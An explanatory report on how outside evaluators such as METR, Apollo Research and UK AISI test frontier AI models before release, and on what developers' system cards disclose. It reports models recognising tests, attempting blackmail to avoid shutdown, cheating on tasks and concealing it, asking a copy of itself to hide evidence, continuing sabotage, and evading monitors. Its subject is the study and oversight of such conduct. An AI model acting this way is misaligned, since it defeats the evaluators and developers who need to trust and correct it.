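Its main measurement was the "time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. To find it, METR estimates how long each of a set of software tasks takes a skilled person, has the model attempt them all, and fits a curve relating success to task length. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to 4.5 hours, compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for OpenAI's o3. The result fitted the existing trend and seemed far below what any of the three dangers would require.

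The measurement would be misleading if GPT-5 had deliberately done badly, or if OpenAI knew how to get far more out of it. METR therefore sent OpenAI a list of questions that it calls an assurance checklist. OpenAI's system card summarizes the answers under three assumptions that METR needed to make:

- Training had not taught the model to mislead evaluators. OpenAI said that relevant capabilities "were not artificially suppressed" and that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its chain of thought.
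- The model was not suddenly much better at sandbagging or sabotage. OpenAI said that the capabilities METR had measured were in line with the increase in training compute, and that it had no particular reason to think the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR assumed.
- OpenAI's own evidence agreed with METR's. The company knew of nothing that directly contradicted the main results, and of no prompting technique or internal tool that would drastically improve performance.

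METR used these answers to decide how far to trust its tests. The AI monitor reviewed the 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. That result would have been weak evidence if OpenAI had trained the model to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, which is why METR needed the first answer. People who read some of the reasoning found that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested and changed its approach accordingly. In one run it correctly identified a METR task by name.

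METR acknowledged that it had taken no rigorous precautions against a model trying to fool it, and that a sufficiently capable model could have succeeded. It thought this unlikely because such a model would have required a sudden jump in ability, and nothing in OpenAI's answers suggested one. It concluded that all three dangers were unlikely, and would probably remain so after another improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5. METR said the background information made it much more confident than it had been in its previous pre-deployment evaluations. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) called the evaluation "a big step forward".

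The answers were still only the company's word. When METR used a similar checklist for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it said it had not independently verified the statements and was assuming they were true. Even so, specific written answers are useful, because a company takes a bigger risk by answering a direct question falsely than by leaving something out of a system card.

OpenAI reviewed METR's report on GPT-5 before publication. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Lucas Sato of METR said METR had redacted details and exact wording from the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had shared with OpenAI on August 1. Sato said none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone.

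For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR described the terms in more detail. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. METR informally understood that they would check only for confidential material, and said it had changed no conclusions at their request. METR could publish anything that relied only on access the public now had. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so the more it shared in confidence, the more of the report it could block. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The same approval requirement applied when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR again had OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire and access to the model's raw reasoning.

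METR's other reservation about the GPT-5 work was that access had come too late. A model that can sabotage research or escape human control is dangerous as soon as the company starts using it internally, and someone could steal it before its release. If METR had found a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed. A longer period just before launch would not have fixed that. METR recommended assessing these risks before or during training, with a margin for further progress.

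### Why Apollo Research gave no assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday, January 24, 2026, and another on Monday, January 26. Anthropic released the model on Thursday, February 5. Apollo had at most eight business days between the second checkpoint and the launch, and according to miclchen, it has indicated that it had less time than that.

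In preliminary tests, Apollo found no "egregious misalignment", but the model very often said it thought it was being tested. Good behaviour in a test for deception is weak evidence if the model knows it is being tested. Apollo concluded that it would learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop. It decided not to give a formal assessment and stated that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

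Apollo was right to avoid saying that it had looked and found nothing seriously wrong. The statement would have been accurate, but many readers would have taken it as reassurance. Anthropic also deserves some credit for printing a summary co-written with Apollo and for saying plainly that the work "did not yield conclusive results". It still released the model without the further experiments, but said it remained interested in testing with Apollo.

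UK AISI did reach findings on the same model in three working days. It tested one risk, whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if a company used it internally, and compared the results with those of Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. It found no sabotage. In its tests, Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for each of the older models.

That finding may not contradict Apollo's, because the two organizations used different tests and a model may notice a test without mentioning it. When UK AISI showed Opus 4.6 two conversations and asked which one was an evaluation, the model chose correctly 80% of the time, more often than either older model. UK AISI warned that this awareness complicated its results, and that the model might commit sabotage very rarely or only when confident of escaping notice. Anthropic's internal analysis largely agreed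 with UK AISI's findings, including the high rate of unspoken awareness. To find out how much that awareness had improved the model's behaviour in either set of tests, evaluators would have needed new experiments of the kind Apollo had no time to build.

Anthropic's own staff were also "under time pressure" when they used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that was testing it, analyse results and fix problems. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use this work to influence tests of its abilities. It did not think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6, but warned that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept changes to their code that they don't fully understand.

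## What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose in their system cards

Most people learn about outside tests from the developer, which decides what goes into its system card. Readers need to know who ran the test, which model version they tested and what access they had. They also need to know who wrote the account of the test, whether a fuller report exists elsewhere, and whether the developer publishes unfavorable results. OpenAI reports many unfavorable results in its recent cards but mostly doesn't say who worded them. In September 2026, Anthropic published text that METR had drafted and Anthropic had been free to edit.

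### The 2025 cards

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, lists nine outside evaluators for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. SecureBio tested biology and Pattern Labs (now Irregular) tested cyberattacks. METR looked at autonomy and sabotage, and Apollo Research looked at deception. Gray Swan and FAR.AI tried to break the safeguards, while CAISI and UK AISI tested both capabilities and safeguards. The ninth was Microsoft's red team, which is hard to count as independent because Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI. The institute lists only UK AISI and Apollo for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released the following month. Both tested for misaligned behaviour.

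OpenAI gave its evaluators early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. The deepest access it gave any evaluator was to a "helpful-only" model, which has neither safety training nor filters. Anthropic's evaluators worked on pre-release snapshots and sent the company their first findings, which it tried to reproduce on those snapshots and on the final version. This partly solves the problem of outsiders testing a version that differs from the released one, but readers have to trust the company's own check.

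Both companies wrote their own summaries of what the evaluators found. OpenAI asked the evaluators to confirm the facts in its summaries but kept the final say over the card. Evaluators of either company's models could also publish separately, after the company had reviewed and possibly cut the text. According to the Future of Life Institute, the outside tests of GPT-5 finished only after OpenAI had deployed the model widely inside the company, which is the timing METR had objected to.

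### When the two companies tested each other

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house alignment tests on each other's models, and both published their results on August 27. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already available to customers, so the tests could not affect the decision to release them. Each company tested the other's models through an API, the interface that lets software send prompts to a model. Some safeguards outside the models were relaxed so that filters would not interrupt the tests.

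Anthropic mostly placed the models in long simulated situations to see whether they would help with misuse, flatter users, sabotage work or resist being shut down. Overall, it found o3 at least as well behaved as its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with plainly harmful projects, including making drugs and planning attacks. All models from both companies sometimes tried blackmail to keep themselves running when the scenario gave them a strong incentive and a clear opportunity.

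OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones, but worse than its own o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. On questions designed to provoke factual mistakes, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. o3 and o4-mini answered more often and got more wrong.

A company that evaluates a competitor's models gains if they look bad, though when the testing is mutual, each company also has a reason to go easy on the other. But a competitor has engineers who build such models, plenty of computing power, and private tests that its rival has not trained its models to pass. Using these private tests makes the scores less useful for ranking the companies, because each company's models had an advantage on the tests used during their own development. OpenAI cautioned that differences in access and familiarity made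 exact comparisons unfair.

Both companies reported results favourable to the other. Anthropic praised o3, and OpenAI ranked Claude first at handling conflicts between developers' and users' instructions. That is encouraging, although it is easier to be candid about models that are already on sale. Giving a rival an unreleased model would be harder.

### OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI made them generally available on July 9, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) names five outside evaluators and also describes work by four unnamed private red-teaming organizations.

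| Evaluator and subject | Version and access, according to OpenAI | Least favourable finding in the card |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio: biology | Two pre-release checkpoints and a "railfree" version, with biological filters off | The model could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience |
| Irregular: cyberattacks | Sol, run in Irregular's own agent program | Sol found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used systems |
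| UK AISI: cyberattacks | "Early access" to Sol | Sol completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, against 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5 |
| UK AISI: sabotage and monitoring | Sol with its full chain of thought | Sol often played down or left out its cheating when it reported to the user |
| UK AISI: safeguards | The safety monitor's reasoning, the exact policy wording and live labels from the filters | UK AISI found jailbreaks that worked across many cyber requests in every round |
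| METR: AI research ability | Not given | Sol cheated so often that METR could not measure its ability robustly |
| Apollo Research: deception | Sol; the checkpoint is not given | Sol mentioned being tested less often than GPT-5.5 did, which may only mean that its awareness is harder to see |
| Four unnamed organizations: jailbreaks | A custom interface with the monitor's reasoning and live filter labels, from June 3 | None described individually |

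"Railfree" appears to be OpenAI's word for a model with its safeguards off. Only SecureBio's entry specifies checkpoints. OpenAI says when the unnamed organizations' access began and that their testing lasted more than a month, but it gives no dates for the five named evaluators. All the outside capability results are for Sol. OpenAI argues that if Sol falls short of the highest level of cyber risk, the weaker Terra and Luna must too. This is a sensible argument about the limits of the smaller models' capabilities, but it doesn't show how they behave.

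The entries describe the evaluators in the third person ("SecureBio found"), so readers cannot tell who wrote them. Only METR's entry has a label, which identifies it as OpenAI's summary and directs readers to the full report.

The card is unusually open about unfavourable findings. Over several rounds, UK AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI tried to fix them. UK AISI jailbroke the model each time, often within hours, and some of the jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing attacks that exploit them. OpenAI says that by launch it had worked to reproduce and counter the reported jailbreaks, and that UK AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

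The card's opening summary lists six things to know about the release, including that OpenAI's safeguard testing was "more intensive than for any earlier release". It mentions external testers but not that the British government's testers, UK AISI, had beaten the safeguards in every round. Later in the card, OpenAI says it mitigated all the findings of four other organizations before launch. That sounds much more reassuring than UK AISI's account, but the card doesn't name the four organizations, so readers can't ask them whether they agree.

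OpenAI also gives too little context for some of its numbers. UK AISI found no confirmed case of Sol sabotaging AI safety research unprompted. When UK AISI placed the model in situations where sabotage was already under way, Sol actively continued it in about 1% of runs. In 76% of those cases, or a little under 1% of these runs, the model reasoned about the sabotage but did not tell the user. OpenAI does not give the number of runs, so the 76% could rest on a handful of cases or on hundreds.

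The comparisons with earlier models are uncertain too. UK AISI could read Sol's full chain of thought but not those of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, and OpenAI warns readers about this. Successes on the simulated company network rose from 2 to 7, which suggests a large improvement, but ten attempts per model are too few to confirm it. The network was also smaller and simpler than most real ones and had no active defenders.

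### METR's own account of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR published its findings on June 26, the day OpenAI began a limited preview of the models. The findings include details that OpenAI left out of its summary, such as what METR could access. METR had the final checkpoint, the railfree version, the raw chain of thought, and a guide to setting up the program that runs OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Including this information would have made the card more persuasive, since readers have good reason to ask whether outsiders tested the real model.

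METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, as it had for GPT-5. It defined cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task ruled out. Sol cheated at a higher detected rate than any public model METR had evaluated with the same simple agent program. In one task, it put code that would reveal the hidden tests into its interim submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

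The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which puts Sol's time horizon at about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the attempts as successes raises the estimate above 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks and gives an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

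METR did not treat any of these figures as a robust measurement. Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure may underrate a model that could have done the task without cheating, while scoring it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. By contrast, the previous November METR had reported a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes.

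METR still concluded that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible. Because its main test had not worked, METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, both of which suggested that Sol was not far beyond existing models. That inference is reasonable, but it depends partly on OpenAI's own numbers.

METR focused on capability and did not try to test alignment thoroughly. It noticed that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents, because this suggested the company would also catch worse behaviour, such as systematic attempts to gain power.

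The argument assumes that worse behaviour would be about as easy to spot as the cheating. METR acknowledged this weakness, saying it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It said a traditional pre-release evaluation could never settle the question, and that evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

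OpenAI's summary includes the most important bad news, the high rate of cheating and the unreliable measurement. It omits all three estimates, the comparison with other public models, the concealment, and METR's warning that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. It also omits METR's praise for OpenAI's monitoring, so the omissions did not all favour the company.

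In a passage labelled as a summary of METR's report, OpenAI also says it believes the cheating may reflect better instruction-following and training meant to make the model more persistent. METR did not offer that explanation. It mentioned the model's own tendencies and the wording of prompts and tasks. OpenAI's explanation may be right, and its own experiments point the same way, but the company should have presented it separately from the summary.

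METR's conclusion was also weaker than what OpenAI needed to show. OpenAI determined that Sol was below the High threshold for AI self-improvement in its Preparedness Framework. METR said only that it did not believe Sol reached Critical, the threshold above High. A reader who sees METR's name in the self-improvement section could easily think METR supported OpenAI's stronger claim.

The card also reports that Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples in UK AISI's cyber tests, slightly less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, at 15%. UK AISI and METR used different tasks, so both can be right, but METR's report alone doesn't show that Sol cheats more than GPT-5.5 in every setting.

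### Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the external evaluators that tested the model before its release on September 22, 2026.

METR (2026) had API access for 10 business days, half the 20-day yardstick from the previous section. It had disclosed no testing period for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR chose five tasks, mainly to see how the model handles long and difficult work. One was a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Another tested the model's judgement of conceptual arguments.

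METR examined whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It called the evaluation preliminary. It did not assess the model's alignment or set out to check whether the model complied with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

METR drafted the summary in Anthropic's card, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final version. METR's web page carries the same text, with a note explaining this process. Readers of the card therefore get METR's own description of its limits, which OpenAI's readers get only if they follow a link. But outsiders can't see what Anthropic changed, if anything, while they can compare OpenAI's summary with METR's post.

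OpenAI's arrangement is better for careful readers, even though OpenAI also had to approve METR's post, because it produced a longer account in the evaluator's name that revealed the omissions described above. Many people will read only the card, and Anthropic's arrangement is better for them. A developer could easily do both by printing the evaluator's summary in the card and letting the evaluator publish a longer report.

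Anthropic determined that Opus 5.5 was far from replacing its research scientists and engineers, and that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. The card's executive summary gives the outside result in one sentence, which says that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". Findings can be consistent with a claim even if the testing did little to check it, and METR had asked about dramatic acceleration without trying to verify a specific threshold.

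Elsewhere in the executive summary, Anthropic reports unfavourable results from its own tests. For example, when the model worked as an agent without the extra safeguards used in the released product, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. The one sentence on outside testing contains no comparable result.

METR's work on Claude Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, depended even more on Anthropic. METR (2026) based its assessment primarily on information from Anthropic and on background knowledge about trends and earlier models. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a member of the team that tracks AI's contribution to the company's research. METR ran its own tests to complement that evidence, again over 10 business days and this time with the model's reasoning visible. As with Opus 5.5,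 Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before it went into the system card.

Using company data makes sense for measuring how much AI speeds up work inside the company. But it means that the METR reviews cited in the GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5.1 system cards were largely judgments of evidence the developer had produced, and they are useful only as far as that evidence is honest and complete.

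### Evaluators who come and go

The outside evaluators differ from card to card, sometimes within a few months. The table gives examples from 2026 and is not a full list for each model.

| Model and date of card | Outside testing includes |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | UK AISI on sabotage, Apollo Research on deception, Andon Labs |
| GPT-5.5, April | Irregular, CAISI and UK AISI on cyberattacks, Apollo Research on sandbagging |
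| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | METR on AI research |
| GPT-5.6, July | SecureBio, Irregular, UK AISI, METR, Apollo Research |
| Claude Opus 5, July | UK AISI on simulated network attacks |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September | METR on AI research |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Gray Swan on hidden malicious instructions, UK AISI, Apollo Research |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September | METR on AI research, Frontier Design |

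METR tested GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, but it has no entry in the self-improvement section of OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5. It returned for GPT-5.6. In early 2026, METR was studying the most capable internal models at OpenAI and three other companies for a broader risk assessment. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes this approach as more promising than testing one model at its release. That work may have affected what else METR took on, but the timing alone doesn't establish why it has no entry for GPT-5.5.

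CAISI, by contrast, had a section on cyberattacks in the GPT-5.5 card but none in the GPT-5.6 card. OpenAI had still shown US government officials what the new models could do and, at their request, began with a small group of trusted partners, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). OpenAI doesn't explain the missing section in the July card. CAISI may have done no comparable tests, or its results may have stayed private.

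UK AISI's role in OpenAI's cards grew over the same period. In the GPT-5.5 card, Apollo's sandbagging tests were the only outside work listed between the capability tests and the safeguards. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added UK AISI's tests of whether the model would sabotage safety research and how easily a monitor could catch it misbehaving. Earlier cards give these subjects less attention than weapons and hacking, and the results are harder to reduce to a score.

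UK AISI, CAISI and Apollo all worked on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in February, but Anthropic named none of the three in its launch announcement for Opus 5.5. The announcement used the word "including" before METR and Frontier Design, so readers can't tell from it whether the other three had access.

An evaluator's own records can also be incomplete. METR's list of model evaluations includes no Claude model between Claude 3.7 in April 2025 and Opus 5.5 in September 2026. But METR's website has the summary for Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic's June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes METR's testing as consistent with Anthropic's own conclusion about AI research. Counting evaluations from the list would therefore understate METR's work with Anthropic.

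Companies also change cards after publishing them. Two days after the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card came out, Anthropic amended it to credit the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, for its part in a virology test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a longer change log. Six days after release, OpenAI said more about the limits of its alignment tests, adding that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It also removed a plot comparing how often models reason about being graded, saying the plot had caused confusion.

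OpenAI is more forthcoming at the start of the GPT-6 Astra card than at the start of the previous one. It says that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, and that the model could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Outside findings were mixed, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. Apollo found that the model falsified data much less often than Sol. UK AISI found that in a minority of cases it still went beyond its task, including by carrying out simulated attacks on software suppliers, even when the instructions explicitly stated the limits.

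## What Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and other developers disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic name at least some of their evaluators, so readers can check some of what the companies publish against the evaluators' own accounts. Google DeepMind has been slower to name its own. In 2025 its silence about one model led to a political dispute in Britain, where it is based.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

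Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and said the model beat rivals on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". It published no model card. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks and to explain whether and how outsiders, such as government institutes, took part in testing.

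In early April, a Google spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", and Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental". Doshi said Google would collect feedback from a limited release, improve the model, and publish the card when it launched the finished product. But TIME pointed out that Google had already offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

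The card came out 22 days after the release, on April 16, and had only a brief section on safety tests. Google did not mention outside testing in it, according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston, an expert on AI governance, suggested the card might be thin because Google had not finished its safety tests, or because it had a new policy of holding back results until all its users had the model.

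On April 28 Google added a 17-page document with results from specific tests. Google concluded that the model was significantly better than its predecessors in areas such as hacking, but not yet dangerous. The document mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming any. The May update of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 models were generally available. That longer report appeared in late June, three months after the public first got access to the model.

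By then, Google had described its own tests fairly well by the standards of the time. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared how developers report tests for chemical and biological risks. They picked Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4 because their reports were among the most detailed available. The remaining complaints were about how long Google had taken and how little it had disclosed about outside evaluators.

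Sixty British lawmakers made both complaints in an August 29 open letter published by PauseAI, accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The Bishop of Oxford, a signatory, compared an experimental release to a carmaker asking the public to report when the brakes fail. The lawmakers wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed schedule, and name every government agency and outside group that tests a model, with exact dates.

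Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. A spokesperson said its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, underwent "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". Google also told TIME that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that UK AISI had received the model only after its release on March 25.

Someone who read only the first part of the reply would probably assume that the British government had checked the model before its public release. UK AISI's findings could have influenced later versions and safeguards, but not the decision to release the model in March.

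Whether Google broke its Seoul promises depends partly on how one reads them. The lawmakers had a strong case on timing, since a model that hundreds of millions of people can use is deployed in any ordinary sense of the word. Their case that Google should have named its testers was weaker, because a promise to explain whether and how outsiders took part does not clearly require naming them. Still, a passing reference to "third-party external testers" explains very little.

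Like Google, OpenAI was late with a safety report, publishing the one for its Deep Research tool 22 days after launch. It published none for GPT-4.1, which it argued was "not a frontier model". Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British branch, said the group had concentrated on Google because it was close by.

### Eight companies compared in November 2025

The Future of Life Institute published an indicator on external safety testing that November. It covered one model from each of eight companies. The institute recorded who the evaluators were, what they tested, and how much access they had and for how long. It also recorded whether the company kept copies of the test questions, whether evaluators could publish freely, and whether they finished testing before staff throughout the company began using the model. It took its answers from public documents and a survey that companies filled in.

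It had named evaluators for only three of the eight: Anthropic and OpenAI, both discussed in the previous section, and the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai reported in the survey that it had worked with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology on "general safety issues" for its GLM-4.6 model. The academy is subordinate to China's industry ministry.

The survey answers from Google, xAI and Z.ai describe generous terms:

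- Google's evaluators of Gemini 2.5 Pro had black-box access with the safety filters off. The longest continuous access was between three and five weeks. Google paid the evaluators and did not keep their prompts or the model's answers unless they agreed to share them.
- xAI commissioned outside tests of Grok 4 but did not name the testers. The deepest access it had given outsiders was to a model without safety training or filters, and the longest period was more than five weeks. It released the same version that had gone through the final round of safety tests. Evaluators could publish after xAI had reviewed their text and possibly made cuts.
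- Z.ai also gave access to a model without safety training or filters, and set no limit on the number of prompts. Evaluators could publish without its approval once the model was out.

The institute lists "Not Mentioned" for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. A company would get that entry if it published nothing on the subject and did not answer the survey, however much outside testing it had arranged.

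Google and xAI reported giving evaluators more time than OpenAI, whose longest period was between two and three weeks. xAI's five weeks would meet the 20-business-day yardstick, and Google's longest period may have met it too. But neither company said which evaluator had that long or when, so outsiders can't confirm the figures. Readers can check OpenAI's answer for GPT-5 against METR's published account of its three weeks, which makes it better evidence of good practice than xAI's longer but unconfirmed period.

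The version that outsiders tested also casts doubt on Google's figure of three to five weeks of testing before deployment. The institute identifies that version as "Preview 05-06", which appears to mean May 6, six weeks after the first public release. For this version, "before deployment" could only mean before the finished product came out in June. The clear definition of deployment that the lawmakers demanded therefore matters for the testing figures as well as the date of the card.

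The evaluators chose their own methods, as they had for Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024, and gave Google their analyses and raw data. Google's staff then rated how harmful the model's outputs were and wrote the reports, so readers could not tell whether an evaluator considered a result more serious than Google did.

None of the eight companies reported giving outsiders gradients (measures of how a small change in a model's weights would alter its answers) or activations. The EU's Code of Practice lists both as examples of adequate access.

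A company's documents may name an outside body that did no testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes cyber tests that one company ran in UK AISI's Inspect program. Anyone can use Inspect, and a company that does so is still testing its own model.

### Google DeepMind from Gemini 3 to Gemini 4

Google now reports on severe risks under its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for identifying dangerous capabilities and deciding how to respond. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) dates the framework's first version to May 2024 and its third to September 2025. The framework covers four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research; and harmful manipulation. It also takes an exploratory approach to misalignment.

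Google published this report in the same month it released the model, much sooner than it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but again did not name the outside testers. A contributor to a discussion on the newsletter thezvi found the omission hard to understand, and argued that named testers could at least confirm the basic facts on the day of release and say that they had no overwhelming objection, even if their full reports took longer. This modest request answers the usual objection that careful outside reports take too long to write.

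A few weeks later, in a December 11, 2025 post about a wider partnership with UK AISI, Google DeepMind (2025) listed Apollo Research, Vaultis, Dreadnode "and more" as partners in testing its models, including Gemini 3. It had given TIME the same three names in August. The passage did not match evaluators to models or give any findings, so a reader could not tell from it whether Apollo had tested Gemini 3 for deception or what the result was.

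Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* provides for involving external parties "where required or appropriate". The 2024 version had a similar qualification. Unless a law or contract requires outside testing, Google decides when it is appropriate.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has a general section on independent external testing and another on work with other third parties. Its chapters on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation each have their own section on outside tests. The card Google published eighteen months earlier for its best model at the time did not mention outsiders at all.

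These sections are short, a page or two each in a report of more than 90 pages. Google's assessments of automated AI research and of loss of control have no such sections, although they may mention outside work elsewhere. METR and Apollo Research specialize in those two subjects, where a company's own judgement is hardest to check. Google did take part in METR's study of several companies' internal models in early 2026.

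### Meta from Llama 4 to Muse

Meta's model card for Llama 4, released in April 2025, was about as brief as Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and safety researchers criticised it for the same reason. A year later, Meta promised to publish Safety & Preparedness Reports for its most capable models that would explain its release decisions and describe "where our evaluations fell short".

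Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* names Apollo Research as an independent tester. According to the report, Apollo tested a version from shortly before launch and found that it recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had observed. The model often described the scenarios as "alignment traps" and reasoned that it should behave honestly because someone was evaluating it.

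Meta then checked whether this awareness had changed the model's behaviour, and found evidence that it had in 3 of 20 evaluations. It said that none of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or affected the decision to launch. Most of the affected tests came from outside the company and used publicly available material, which Meta thought might have contributed. This is plausible, since a model may have seen such material during training.

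Meta deserves credit for publishing the finding and following it up, but the follow-up is less reassuring than it sounds. Meta did it itself, and finding no evidence of an effect in the other 17 evaluations does not show that there was none. Two months earlier, Apollo had declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model's outputs so often stated that it was being tested. Good behaviour from Muse Spark in Apollo's tests calls for the same caution.

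Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers the next version in more than 110 pages and includes interviews with the model conducted before and during deployment. Meta also made this version available to outside developers through an API, which lets independent evaluators run thousands of automated tests without asking Meta for special access. Meta released its latest flagship, Muse Wonder, in October 2026. Like Google, Meta took part in METR's study early that year.

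### xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and went more than a month without publishing a safety report on it, at a time when several of its competitors published one on the day of release. The survey answers about that model's outside testing are therefore unusual. xAI gave the Future of Life Institute details about access and timing that it had not put before its own users.

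xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) came out in April, two months after xAI became part of SpaceX. In it, xAI assesses how readily the model assists with malicious use and whether people could lose control of it. It also tests the model's knowledge and skills in three dangerous areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. These categories are close to Google's. The card gives readers something to compare with other companies' results, which they lacked when Grok 4 came out.

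xAI has also worked with at least one well-known evaluator. METR lists it with OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that have provided access and tokens (free use of their models) for its evaluations, research and engineering. METR's list of evaluation reports has no entry for a Grok model, and METR does not say there which of these purposes xAI's access served.

Microsoft and Amazon train their own models and sell access to other companies' models. Both have published frontier safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts 12 companies that had done so by December 2025. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies had agreed to publish such a policy, and four more joined later. A policy describes what a company intends to do when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, but not whether an outsider tested a particular model or what they found. Microsoft's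 best-documented role in outside testing is its red team's evaluation of GPT-5 for OpenAI.

### Chinese developers and testing without the developer's help

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) and Z.ai are not among the 12 companies on METR's list of published policies. Chinese developers do often release their models' weights for anyone to download. DeepSeek and Moonshot have done so for their main models, and Alibaba has for many of its Qwen models.

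This lets outsiders evaluate a model without the developer's cooperation. METR published three such evaluations in 2025, covering DeepSeek-V3 in February, DeepSeek-R1 in March, and later DeepSeek and Qwen models in June. All three reports are marked "No company involvement". CAISI, the American government's testing centre, has also evaluated Chinese models.

If a model's weights are public, the evaluator downloads them and runs the model on its own or rented computers. It then connects the model to an agent program, gives it the same tasks that other models have attempted, and compares the scores. If the company keeps the weights private, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max, the evaluator has to use the company's API like any other customer.

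An evaluator that downloads a model's weights has better access to it than any of the eight companies reported giving. It can fine-tune the model to remove refusals, read its activations and calculate log-probabilities. It can test a version that the public has, for as long as it can afford. It needs no permission to publish, and the developer never sees its secret test questions. This model access comes close to AL3, one of the three Access Levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed.

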